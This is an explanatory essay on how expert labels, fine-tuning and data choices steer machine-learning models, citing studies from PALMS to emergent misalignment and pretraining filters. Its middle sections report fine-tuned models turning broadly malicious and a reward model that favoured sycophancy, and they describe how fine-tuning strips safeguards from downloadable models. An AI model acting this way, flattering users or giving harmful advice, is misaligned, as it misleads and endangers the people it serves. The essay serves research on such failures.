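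A change to a language model also tends to spread more widely than a change to a simple risk score. Logistic regression has a separate weight for each feature, so raising the weight on missing permits doesn't change the scores of buildings whose permits are in order. A language model uses largely the same parameters for every subject, so a training example about car repairs can shift its answers about money.

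### How few examples are enough?

Early experiments suggested that experts would not need to write much. Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on just 80 questions and answers in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (2021). They first wrote down the positions, such as opposing unhealthy standards of beauty, that they wanted the model to take on eight sensitive subjects. A professional writer then wrote answers of 40 to 340 words. Seventy of the questions covered ordinary matters such as housing policy, and ten targeted subjects on which the model had done badly.

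Three raters scored how well each answer matched the positions, without knowing which model had produced it. The fine-tuned models did better in every category, and the gain was larger in larger models. On most standard tests of ability, accuracy stayed within 1% of the original model's. Solaiman and Dennison also fine-tuned other copies on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia to check whether any well-written text would work as well. This reduced toxic language less than the question-and-answer examples did. But the passages were not questions and answers, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the chosen positions from the effect of practice at answering questions.

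The examples also had unintended effects. When the researchers collected the words the models used for religious groups, they found that "intelligence", another stereotype, had replaced derogatory words for Jewish people.

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) made a stronger claim for small datasets. They fine-tuned a model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 examples, taking 750 from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and writing 200 of the answers themselves. Crowd workers judged the model's answers equal to or better than GPT-4's on 43% of 300 test prompts. They also tended to prefer its answers to those of a model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. In tests on a smaller model, filtering the examples for quality and style raised the average score by half a point on a six-point scale, while adding more examples of the same kind raised it little.

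Zhou and colleagues proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model gains almost all its knowledge in pretraining and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which format and style to use. If so, experts can choose among behaviours the model already has with relatively few examples, but can't teach it much that is new.

The thousand examples did not make the model reliably safe. Only 13 of them dealt with toxic or malicious requests. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it was more likely to fail when the intent was implicit. The researchers also couldn't choose between versions of the model in the usual way, by comparing their loss on held-out text, because loss didn't track the quality of the answers. They chose a version by hand instead, using a tuning set of 50 prompts.

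Later evidence supports the claim about knowledge better than the claim about style. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers can consistently undo existing safeguards in downloadable models with at most a few hundred more training steps. It would be hard to restore dangerous knowledge that quickly if the safeguards had removed it. But training on a few thousand bad examples can change what a model recommends on unrelated subjects, which goes well beyond style.

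### Clinicians and distressed users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) describes a much larger attempt to steer a model with expert judgement, in conversations where users show signs of psychosis or mania, suicidal thoughts, or an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary-care practitioners helped. Some wrote ideal answers to prompts about mental health, some rated answers from different models, and others analysed answers or advised on the approach. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to good and bad answers, and had outside experts review its definitions and policies.

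OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) dates the resulting update to 3 October. The table gives the company's results. The second column gives its estimate for real conversations, compared with August's version of GPT-5. The third compares the new model with the older GPT-4o, using clinicians' ratings of 1,814 answers to difficult conversations.

| Subject | Fall in undesired answers, real use | Fall in undesired answers, clinicians' ratings | Answers meeting the standard in automated tests, old and new GPT-5 |
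|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27% and 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% and 91% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% | 50% and 97% |

All three measures improved on all three subjects, so the model probably changed in the intended direction. The size of the change is less certain. OpenAI measured its own product against its own definitions. It published the clinicians' ratings only as relative falls, and a fall of 39% could be from 50% to about 30% or from 10% to about 6%. It also doesn't say whether any clinicians both wrote ideal answers and rated the results.

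The clinicians agreed with each other on 71 to 77% of answers, so no model can satisfy all of them at once. If they rated half the answers undesirable, chance alone would give 50% agreement, and 74% agreement would mean a kappa of 0.48, which is weak on the scale given earlier for medical judgements.

The figures also don't show how much the expert-written answers contributed. OpenAI says it "post-trained" the model but doesn't list the methods, and it changed the product at the same time, for instance by sending some sensitive conversations to safer models. GPT-5 and GPT-4o differ in many other ways too. To isolate the clinicians' contribution, OpenAI would have to train the same model twice, changing only whether the training included their answers. None of the measurements show whether distressed users were better off afterwards.

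### How biased judgements reach the model

A team can fine-tune a language model without having experts write every answer. The model produces several candidate answers, people say which they prefer, and the team trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict those preferences. The team then uses the reward model to select the best candidate for each new prompt and fine-tunes the language model on the selected answers. This saves a great deal of writing, but any bias in the preferences can carry over into the answers used as labels.

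Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, tested this by deliberately adding bias. In their task, a model recommends one of two jobs to a person, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. Whenever the preferred answer went against the gender stereotype, they reversed the preference with a set probability. For example, if half of 100 preferences went against the stereotype and that probability was 40%, 70 of the 100 would then favour the stereotype.

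Ordinary reward models are neural networks trained directly on the preferences. When the researchers used them, the bias passed into the fine-tuned models, which gave stereotyped advice more often as the researchers added more bias. The fine-tuned models also began to recommend films based on gender, although the fine-tuning examples were only about jobs.

The researchers then tried a reward model restricted to scores on written criteria. They started from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, a public document on how the models should behave, and turned it into 329 separate criteria, 89 of which they used in the experiments. A language model scores each answer on each criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores:

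reward = w₁ · s₁ + w₂ · s₂ + … + w₈₉ · s₈₉

One criterion measures whether an answer would change if the person's gender changed, but none records which gender benefits. The biased preferences therefore could not directly raise the reward for stereotyped advice, and the share of such advice hardly changed as the bias increased. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues similarly found, using health data, that leaving out features improved a model trained on a biased label. A bias can still influence the model if another criterion happens to correlate with it.

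Written criteria also let experts see what the preferences reward. For one of the three models in the study, the fitted weight on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) was positive, even though the constitution discourages sycophancy. Gaebler and colleagues replaced that weight with a penalty. Afterwards, the model's rating of a poem or a mathematical solution depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it. The same held for written arguments, which were not in the training data.

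Raising the weight on fulfilling requests made the models more helpful but also more harmful, so someone still has to choose the balance. Experts also cannot control behaviour that none of the criteria describe. The study used models of 12 to 20 billion parameters and bias that the researchers had added themselves.

### Bad examples on one subject, bad behaviour on others

The film recommendations are a mild case of training on one subject affecting a model's answers on others. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported a more alarming one. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code that contained security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. They called this emergent misalignment.

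In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and looked for its cause. For eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers and asked every copy 44 test questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. An answer counted as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

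Every set of wrong answers produced misalignment, and no set of correct answers did. Asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers, which are harder to spot when checking data by eye, caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. Part of that difference may come from the scoring, because obviously wrong answers led to more absurd replies, which the researchers classed as incoherent and did not count.

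The effect can be large. In work by Turner and colleagues, cited by Wang and colleagues, a model with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while 99% of its answers remained coherent. The effect differs from a jailbreak, in which a user tricks a model into dropping its refusals. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), an affected model can still refuse direct requests for harmful help while its answers to open questions become more misaligned.

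Losing safety training can't be the main reason the bad examples make the model misaligned. Wang and colleagues tested this on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became misaligned to a similar degree.

They propose instead that the model takes on a character. Pretraining text includes speech by villains, cheats and sarcastic advisers, and the model learns to imitate them all. Strengthening such a character makes bad advice more likely, which lowers the loss on all 6,000 examples at once. But the character also has views on money, power and other people, which appear in answers on other subjects.

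To test this, the researchers looked at the model's activations, the lists of numbers its layers compute as it processes text. They trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break these lists down into 2.1 million features, few of which are active at a time. They found the features that became more active after training on wrong answers, then added each one to the original model's activations. The feature with the strongest effect is usually active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it suppressed such answers in misaligned copies.

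This is good evidence that such features can cause the behaviour. A further experiment by Wang and colleagues supports the explanation. They trained reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, by giving them a score for each bad answer instead of showing them bad answers to copy. A score carries very little information, yet the models still became broadly misaligned, which suggests that the training strengthened a pattern they already had. Some referred to a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found related features in four models with public parameters. Strengthening single features raised the rate of misaligned answers in normal models to as much as 62%.

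In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) add that a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning help to predict how misaligned its answers will be afterwards. The outcome therefore depends on the starting model as well as the examples, so experts can't assume that a dataset that was safe for one model will be safe for another.

### Would honest mistakes have the same effect?

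In these experiments, most or all of the answers were deliberately wrong. Experts make fewer mistakes, so Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers in sets of 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but for code it took 75%. A careful team would stay well below both figures. But the villain-like feature had already become more active when only 5% of the answers (300) were bad, though the model's test answers still looked normal. Wang and colleagues suggest monitoring such features as an early warning.

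It may also matter who wrote the examples. GPT-4o wrote the wrong answers in these datasets. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, while fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers based on the same content did. This is reassuring about human writing, but the human and synthetic texts also differed in format, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if people wrote bad answers to questions.

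Correct examples can quickly repair most of the damage. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 steps with four examples each, only 0.1% of its test answers were misaligned. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% misaligned. At the end of training, though, the model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Good examples from another subject mostly stopped the bad behaviour from spreading, but the team needed good examples of the same task to fix the original fault.

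### A trait hidden in lists of numbers

In the cases so far, an expert who read the examples closely enough could have found the problem. Cloud and colleagues (2025) described one in which reading would not help, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment in the following steps:

1. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, such as cats.
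2. They asked it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. They deleted every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators, and kept 10,000 examples.
4. They fine-tuned a "student", another copy of the same model, on these numbers without the instruction about animals.
5. They put 50 questions to the student, such as which animal it liked best, and collected 100 answers to each.

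The student often named the teacher's animal. Cloud and colleagues had found the same with several OpenAI models. One explanation is that a model's parameters link seemingly unrelated tokens. If a preference for cats makes the teacher slightly more likely to write certain digits, training the student to write those digits can also make it more likely to write "cat". Nief and colleagues cite a study by Schrodi and colleagues in which the effect disappeared when training excluded the tokens on which teacher and student would make different predictions. This result supports a role for particular digits.

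The effect also depends on how the team fine-tunes. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a popular way to save computing power. Instead of changing a full table of parameters W₀, it leaves the table fixed and adds the product of two much smaller tables:

W = W₀ + (α / r) · B · A

Here B has r columns, A has r rows, and α scales the change. The rank, r, is a hyperparameter. With a rank of 8, the team trains only 64,000 parameters for a 4,000-by-4,000 matrix, instead of all 16 million. Nief and colleagues varied the rank and the short standing instruction that tells the model its name. The table gives the share of answers that mentioned wolves when the teacher loved wolves. Before fine-tuning, that share was 8.9%.

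| Standing instruction in training and testing | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen" in both | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 22.0% |
| "You are ChatGPT" in both | 61.0% | 97.9% | 95.7% | 17.9% |
| "You are Qwen" in training, none in testing | 11.4% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 10.7% |

The trait transferred strongly only at certain ranks, and mostly when the test instruction matched the training one. It did not transfer when the researchers trained all the parameters. They suggest that at some ranks the model can best reproduce the teacher's numbers by also adopting its preference, while a model with more trainable parameters can reproduce the numbers without adopting the preference.

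Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning a fragile artefact of LoRA. That fits their results but is only partly reassuring, because many teams use LoRA and keep the same standing instruction in training and in use. It also may not explain the results with OpenAI's models, since the company doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Emergent misalignment depends less on LoRA, as it appears with full fine-tuning as well as with a LoRA rank of 1. A team that trains on text from another model should therefore test the student for the teacher's known faults, even if the text looks harmless.

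### Settings that preserve safe behaviour

Fine-tuning can also make a model less safe even when every example is harmless. The loss is calculated only on the new examples, so if none of them contains a harmful request, the loss doesn't reward the model for continuing to refuse such requests. Each training step that improves performance on the new task may slightly weaken the model's refusals.

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that this damage often comes from poor training settings rather than an unavoidable trade-off between safety and the new task. They cut unsafe responses from 16% to about 5% by choosing a better learning rate, batch size and number of gradient steps.

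These settings determine how far and how erratically the model moves from its starting point. Zhou and colleagues went through their 1,000 examples 15 times in batches of 32, which makes about 470 steps. Batches of 4 would take 3,750 steps, and each step would follow a noisier gradient because it would average over fewer examples. At the same learning rate, the model could drift much further from the behaviour its developers had tested. A team can compensate by lowering the learning rate or going through the data fewer times.

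There is some evidence that the conflict is partly built in. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares the gradient for a new task with the gradient for safe behaviour. If a training step follows the task gradient g(task) with learning rate η, the loss on safety examples changes by roughly

−η · [g(safety) · g(task)]

The product in brackets multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds the results. If it is negative, the safety loss rises. For a model with two parameters, the gradients might be (3, 1) for the task and (−1, 2) for safety. Their product is −3 + 2 = −1, so a step with a learning rate of 0.01 raises the safety loss by about 0.01. In the paper, the product was mostly negative, even for mathematics and programming.

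This is consistent with Kim and colleagues' findings. A negative product means that each step does some harm, but the total harm also depends on the size and number of the steps, and better settings can teach the task while changing the parameters less. The paper also reports that a single safety example is enough to find the direction that needs protecting. A team could then remove the part of each step that conflicts with that direction. In the two-parameter example, following (2.8, 1.4) instead of (3, 1) would leave the safety loss almost unchanged and still improve the task.

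Adjusting hyperparameters helps less when the examples themselves are bad. Zhang and colleagues tried various learning schedules on a dataset that causes emergent misalignment, and found no convincing case in which the model learned the examples equally well and behaved better on other subjects. Changing the loss is more promising. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* mentions work by Soligo and colleagues that avoids broad misalignment by adding a term based on KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Such a term can penalise the model for departing from its original answers, much as an ordinary penalty discourages large parameters.

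### Removing knowledge before pretraining

Examples added after pretraining can teach a model to refuse a question about biological weapons, but the information needed to answer it may remain in the model's parameters. This matters most for models whose parameters anyone can download, because a user can fine-tune the refusals away. O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep models from learning the information during pretraining. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text with documents related to biological threats filtered out.

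The filter used a list of suspicious terms that a language model had drawn from 24,453 scientific documents. In pretraining, the researchers removed the documents that contained at least two of these terms, 8.42% of the total. In a shorter final phase on higher-quality text, one version of the filter first checked such documents with a small classifier, which reduced the share removed from 9.36% to 4.96%. Experts had labelled part of the classifier's training data to help it tell risky documents from ordinary biology, so they steered the language model indirectly, by influencing which documents it was trained on.

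The researchers used a public multiple-choice test of harmless facts related to biological threats as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on this test, compared with 25% for guessing at random among the four options, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their general knowledge showed no noticeable loss.

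O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted the attack for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text broke those added safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models.

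Adding false information was no substitute for removing true information. The researchers mixed documents with incorrect biology into the final phase of training to mislead the model, but found no convincing benefit. Fine-tuning on these documents often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that even the incorrect documents taught the models enough biology vocabulary to guess better.

A filter takes much more planning than a set of expert answers. The team has to know what to remove before pretraining starts, and correcting a mistake means training again from the beginning. OpenAI's update for distressed users, in contrast, came seven weeks after the version it replaced. A filter can find documents about dangerous viruses by their shared vocabulary, but no list of terms picks out the text that makes a model flatter its users. Removing stories about villains might weaken the characters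 behind emergent misalignment, but Vetter and colleagues didn't test that, and it would also remove a lot of literature from the training data.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt or if a search tool retrieved it. A safeguard called circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its processing of harmful material, prevented this. Combining it with the filter gave better protection than either alone. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models on the removed subject and also supplied the relevant text, every defence failed. Because filtered models can still use retrieved information, a company that keeps its model's parameters private can let trusted biologists search a database of the removed material and deny everyone else access.

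## Why can a model that matches its labels still miss the goal?

A model can still do harm even when its team chooses a sensible target, collects accurate labels and tunes the settings well. A test on held-out cases may not reveal the problem, because those cases come from the same records as the training data. The test measures how well the model predicts what happened under past conditions, but people often want to use the model to change those conditions.

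### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

In the mid-1990s, a large research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that one method produced readable rules, one of which gave patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of death than other patients.

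The records were accurate. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others with pneumonia. The model had correctly learned how likely patients were to die with the care they received, but a hospital deciding whom to send home needs to know how likely they are to die without that care.

Suppose 20% of asthmatics with pneumonia would die if sent home, 5% die with intensive care, and 11% of other pneumonia patients die. A well-fitted model predicts a 5% risk of death for asthmatics, lower than for other patients. A test on more patients from the same hospitals confirms the figure, because those asthmatics also went to intensive care. If hospitals then used the model to send 1,000 asthmatics home, 200 of them would die instead of 50.

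Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, but the researchers decided that the networks were too risky for patients. The researchers assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, although nobody could read the parameters to check. They could have corrected that pattern, but they didn't know what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received especially intensive treatment, and a network could then have recommended sending them home.

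Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a model that experts can read and edit, using 14,199 patients from the same project. It has the form

log-odds of death = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆) + (10 terms for pairs of features)

Each f is a curve fitted to the data that a doctor can view as a graph. The model had an AUC of 0.857, slightly better than random forests (0.846) and logistic regression (0.843), so on this dataset doctors could have a readable model without losing accuracy. It learned the asthma pattern again, but doctors could now delete the asthma curve or redraw it so that asthma raised the score. The model also predicted a lower risk for people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect the same cause and would edit those curves too if an investigation confirmed it.

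Removing the asthma curve would not fully correct the model. In my example, the model would then treat asthmatics like other patients and put their risk at about 11%, still far below the 20% they would face at home. To redraw the curve correctly, doctors need a number that the records don't contain. If the team instead retrains the model without the asthma feature, related features such as wheezing may pick up part of the pattern. Doctors also noticed the asthma curve because it contradicted what they knew, so they could easily approve a wrong curve that looks plausible.

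### Two features that always agree

The asthma pattern was in the data, so any accurate model would tend to learn it. But sometimes several patterns fit the data equally well, and the model ends up learning one of them.

Imagine a city that predicts dangerous buildings from two yes-or-no features, old wiring and the lack of a recent electrical permit. In the training data, every building has both or neither. Of those with both, 80% are dangerous, and of those with neither, 20% are. The city fits a logistic regression:

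ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁ · (old wiring) + w₂ · (no recent permit)

The best fit has b = −1.39 and w₁ + w₂ = 2.77. Any split of 2.77 between the two weights gives the same predictions for every building in the training and test sets.

The city then subsidises solar panels, and many owners get permits for them without replacing their old wiring. If the danger comes from the wiring, 80% of these buildings are still dangerous. The table shows how different versions of the model would score them.

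| Version of the model | Weight on wiring | Weight on permits | Score with both features | Score with old wiring and a recent permit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weight on wiring | 2.77 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Training starts from weights of 1.5 and −0.5 | 2.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Very light penalty on squared weights | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Training starts from weights of −0.5 and 1.5 | 0.39 | 2.39 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
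| All weight on permits | 0 | 2.77 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The starting weights matter because the two features always agree in training, so each step of gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount and the difference between them stays the same. Neural networks usually start from random weights, which depend on a number called the random seed. A penalty makes the result the same every time by splitting the weight evenly between the features, but the resulting 0.50 is also wrong.

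An electrician could quickly resolve this by telling the city to leave permits out of the model's inputs. The city could also inspect a few dozen buildings with old wiring and recent permits before relying on the model. Both steps require somebody to realise that the features might one day conflict.

### What a random seed can change

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. To test for this, they trained the same model repeatedly, changing only the random seed. They then ran stress tests on the resulting models, using cases chosen to check how a model behaves under conditions that an ordinary test doesn't cover.

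In one experiment, 50 copies of an image classifier had almost the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Pixelation reduced accuracy for all the copies, but the wider spread shows that the random seed affected how much.

They also trained 100 versions of a language model on each of two tasks: judging how similar two sentences are and working out whom a pronoun refers to. For each version, they measured the correlation between its gender associations for jobs and the real share of women in those jobs. On the pronoun task, accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%, but the correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. On the similarity task, it ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. More accurate versions did not consistently rely more on gender,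 so a team could choose a version with weaker stereotypes and lose little or no accuracy.

Medical models had the same weakness. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease and tested them on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. The copies' performance varied more on these images than on the ordinary test set. The new-camera set had only 287 images, against 3,712 in the ordinary one, but a statistical test suggested that its size did not explain the difference. The evidence was weaker for a model of skin conditions. Its accuracy on one skin type varied between copies by more than chance would easily explain, but the researchers call that result exploratory.

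Another model predicted acute kidney injury from the records of 703,782 patients. The records show the results of blood tests and when staff ordered them, and the timing partly reflects ward routines. When the researchers shifted the times and removed tests that weren't directly relevant to the diagnosis, 15 versions of the model got worse by different amounts. In two versions that differed only in their random seed, these edits mostly changed decisions about different patients.

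In a preliminary experiment, a kidney model trained without the time of day did as well on the ordinary test. This suggests that experts can sometimes constrain a model without lowering its test accuracy. If many models are equally accurate, doctors can insist on one that ignores ward routines. But in the pneumonia case, correcting the asthma pattern would probably lower measured accuracy a little, because asthmatics in the test records died less often.

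Stress tests only cover problems that somebody thought to test for, and passing one is weak evidence that a model will pass another. In experiments with models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, versions that did well on one stress test were often no better than average on others. The results also apply only to the version tested, so a team that retrains every month with a new seed has to repeat its stress tests each time.

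### Shortcuts that raise the test score

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but that people don't want the model to rely on, like the backgrounds in the waterbird pictures. D'Amour and colleagues cite a study by Winkler and colleagues of a skin-cancer model that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around lesions they considered cancerous, so the ink in the photographs reflected their judgement. A clinic that wants the model to help make that judgement will often have no ink in its photographs.

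Another seed is unlikely to fix this. The doctors may have known things that the photograph doesn't show, so a model that uses the ink can score higher than one that ignores it. The team needs pictures without ink for both training and testing. With the wiring and permits, by contrast, the test score was the same whichever feature the model used, and a different seed could help or hurt.

Comparing several copies of the model helps to tell these situations apart. If every copy fails the same stress test in the same way, the training data probably favor the shortcut, and the team needs different data. If only some copies fail, the data don't determine whether a copy learns the shortcut, and the team can select a better copy or add a constraint. Emergent misalignment in language models may also arise this way, since training examples about car repairs don't specify how to answer questions about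 power.

### The same patient, different answers

Equally accurate models can disagree even about ordinary cases, which *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) calls predictive multiplicity. For example, two models that are each wrong about 100 of 1,000 patients are both 90% accurate. They may make the same mistakes and never disagree, or make entirely different mistakes and disagree about 200 patients. The bank models that caught similar amounts of fraud but treated age groups differently are a related case.

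Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, measured the problem on five kinds of medical image. For each kind, they trained 50 copies of each of four network designs, changing only the random starting weights of the last layer. On some images the 50 copies did not all agree, so the patient's diagnosis could depend on which copy the hospital installed. The share of such images ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound scans.

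The 50% figure calls for some caution because the ultrasound test set had only 156 images, and an image counted if even one copy's prediction differed from the rest. The copies also may not all have been equally good. The researchers' main test found almost no significant differences in accuracy, but it can miss small ones. A second test, which compares two models image by image, found more. For one design on abdominal scans, only 12% of the other copies were statistically indistinguishable from the best on the test data. Even so, a hospital could not easily have picked the best copy in advance, because copies that did well on the tuning data often did worse on the test data.

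Two models can give the same yes-or-no answer for every person but different risk estimates. In an example from *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), one such model estimates a person's risk at 9.3% and the other at 40.0%. If a hospital later lowered its decision threshold to 20%, that person's treatment would depend on which model it used.

A hospital can run several copies of a model, accept an answer only when all of them agree, and send the remaining cases to a doctor. Lockfisch and colleagues found that this generally made the answers more accurate and consistent, though it uses more of the doctors' time. Larger networks also helped when they were more accurate. For eye scans, a larger network raised average accuracy from 86.7% to 91.1%, and the share of images on which all copies agreed grew by about 10 percentage points. For chest X-rays, accuracy and agreement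 hardly changed.

Agreement does not prove that the copies are right. All the copies got some of the same chest X-rays wrong, so the hospital's system would have accepted those wrong answers without warning. Fifty copies of the pneumonia model could likewise all predict that asthma lowers the risk of death.

### What changes once people use the model

A model's accuracy can also decline after launch because the people it scores have changed. Suppose a team builds an eye-disease model for general screening, where 5% of people have the disease, and a specialist clinic where 20% have it starts to use the model. If the disease looks the same in both places, the clinic can correct a score of 0.10 as follows:

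new odds = (0.10 / 0.90) × (0.20 / 0.80) / (0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 0.53, or a probability of about 35%

Monitoring would reveal the problem, because the clinic would find far more disease than the scores predicted. The clinic could then recalibrate the model on its own patients. But recalibration can't restore details that a new camera fails to capture, or teach the model to recognise a form of the disease that was missing from its training data.

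A policy change can make previously correct labels wrong. Suppose a forum starts to ban insults against politicians, which reverses the correct label for 400 of the 10,000 posts in its test set. A model that follows the new rule perfectly would score 96% against the old labels, while one that still follows the old rule would score 100%. The team should relabel its tuning and test sets first, or its hyperparameter search will select against the better model. If labellers recorded which guideline they applied to each post, the team can find the affected posts quickly.

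Relabelling works less well for recorded outcomes. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* points out that asthmatics have a lower risk from pneumonia only if doctors treat them quickly and aggressively. If a hospital changes its rules for intensive care, its old records describe treatment it no longer gives. No expert can tell for certain from a surviving patient's file what would have happened under the new rules.

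People also respond to a score once they learn what affects it. Suppose 600 of 1,000 buildings without recent permits are dangerous, compared with 200 of 1,000 buildings with them. If the owners of 300 dangerous buildings take out permits for trivial jobs, the share that is dangerous becomes 43% without permits and 38% with them. Permits then barely help to identify dangerous buildings, and no building is safer. A city might keep its features secret, as the IRS does, but this makes it harder for owners to challenge a mistaken score. A better option is to use features that owners can change only by fixing the problem, such as the condition of the wiring, so that lowering the score also reduces the danger.

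### When predictions shape the next labels

Acting on a model's correct predictions can create the asthma pattern in the data used to train its next version. For example, a group of pneumonia patients might have a 30% risk of dying if sent home and a 10% risk if admitted. The first model correctly rates them as high-risk, and the hospital admits them all. In the next year's records, 10% of them died, compared with, say, 12% of other patients. If the hospital retrains the model on those records, the new version will rate the group as low-risk and recommend sending them home.

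Inspections can go wrong in a similar way. In a hypothetical city, two districts each have 1,000 buildings, 20% of them dangerous. In the first year, inspectors visit 60 buildings in one district and 40 in the other, and find 12 and 8 violations. If the city counts uninspected buildings as safe, it records violation rates of 1.2% and 0.8%. A model trained on these figures could lead the city to make all of its next 100 visits in the first district. Inspectors would find about 20 violations there and none in the second district. The gap in the records would grow every year, although the districts are equally dangerous.

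Leaving out uninspected buildings removes that error, but the selective labels problem remains. A building with a wrongly low score gets no visit, so the model never receives the label that would correct it. Ordinary monitoring misses the same buildings because the city can see only whether inspectors find violations at the places the model selects.

The best remedy is to make some decisions without the model. San José wanted to inspect 300 properties every three months, or about 1,200 a year. If the city chose 10% of these at random from the properties with low scores, and 8% of such properties were dangerous, inspectors would find about 10 dangerous properties a year. That is enough to show that the model misses some dangerous properties, but too few for it to learn much about why they are dangerous. Hospitals have less freedom to do this because, as Caruana and colleagues note, randomising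 patients' care just to get better data is usually unethical. A hospital can at least record each patient's treatment, so that analysts know which deaths and recoveries followed intensive care, but the records may omit some of the doctors' reasons for choosing that treatment.

### Can a model be better than the people who labelled its data?

Training averages out labellers' unrelated mistakes but keeps the ones they share, as a majority vote does. A model can therefore be more accurate than any of its labellers, but if each is right 80% of the time and half of the mistakes are ones that everyone makes, the model's accuracy can't get above about 90%.

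Whether a model learns the mistakes in its labels also depends on its input features. For example, two inspectors might rate buildings' fire risk from 0 to 10. One rates buildings 2 points too high in the morning and 2 points too low in the afternoon. The other rates old buildings 2 points too high and new ones 2 points too low. Both have an average squared error of 4. A model given each building's age but not the time of the visit will learn the second inspector's errors in full. It will average out the first inspector's errors if visits are split evenly between morning and afternoon and the time is unrelated to the model's features.

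*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves a general version of this for linear models trained with squared error. Only the part of a labeller's error that remains after training matters, so picking the most accurate labellers can be a mistake. In one example, the labellers have an average squared error of 5 in two situations, but the model trained on their labels has an error of 3 in one and 6 in the other.

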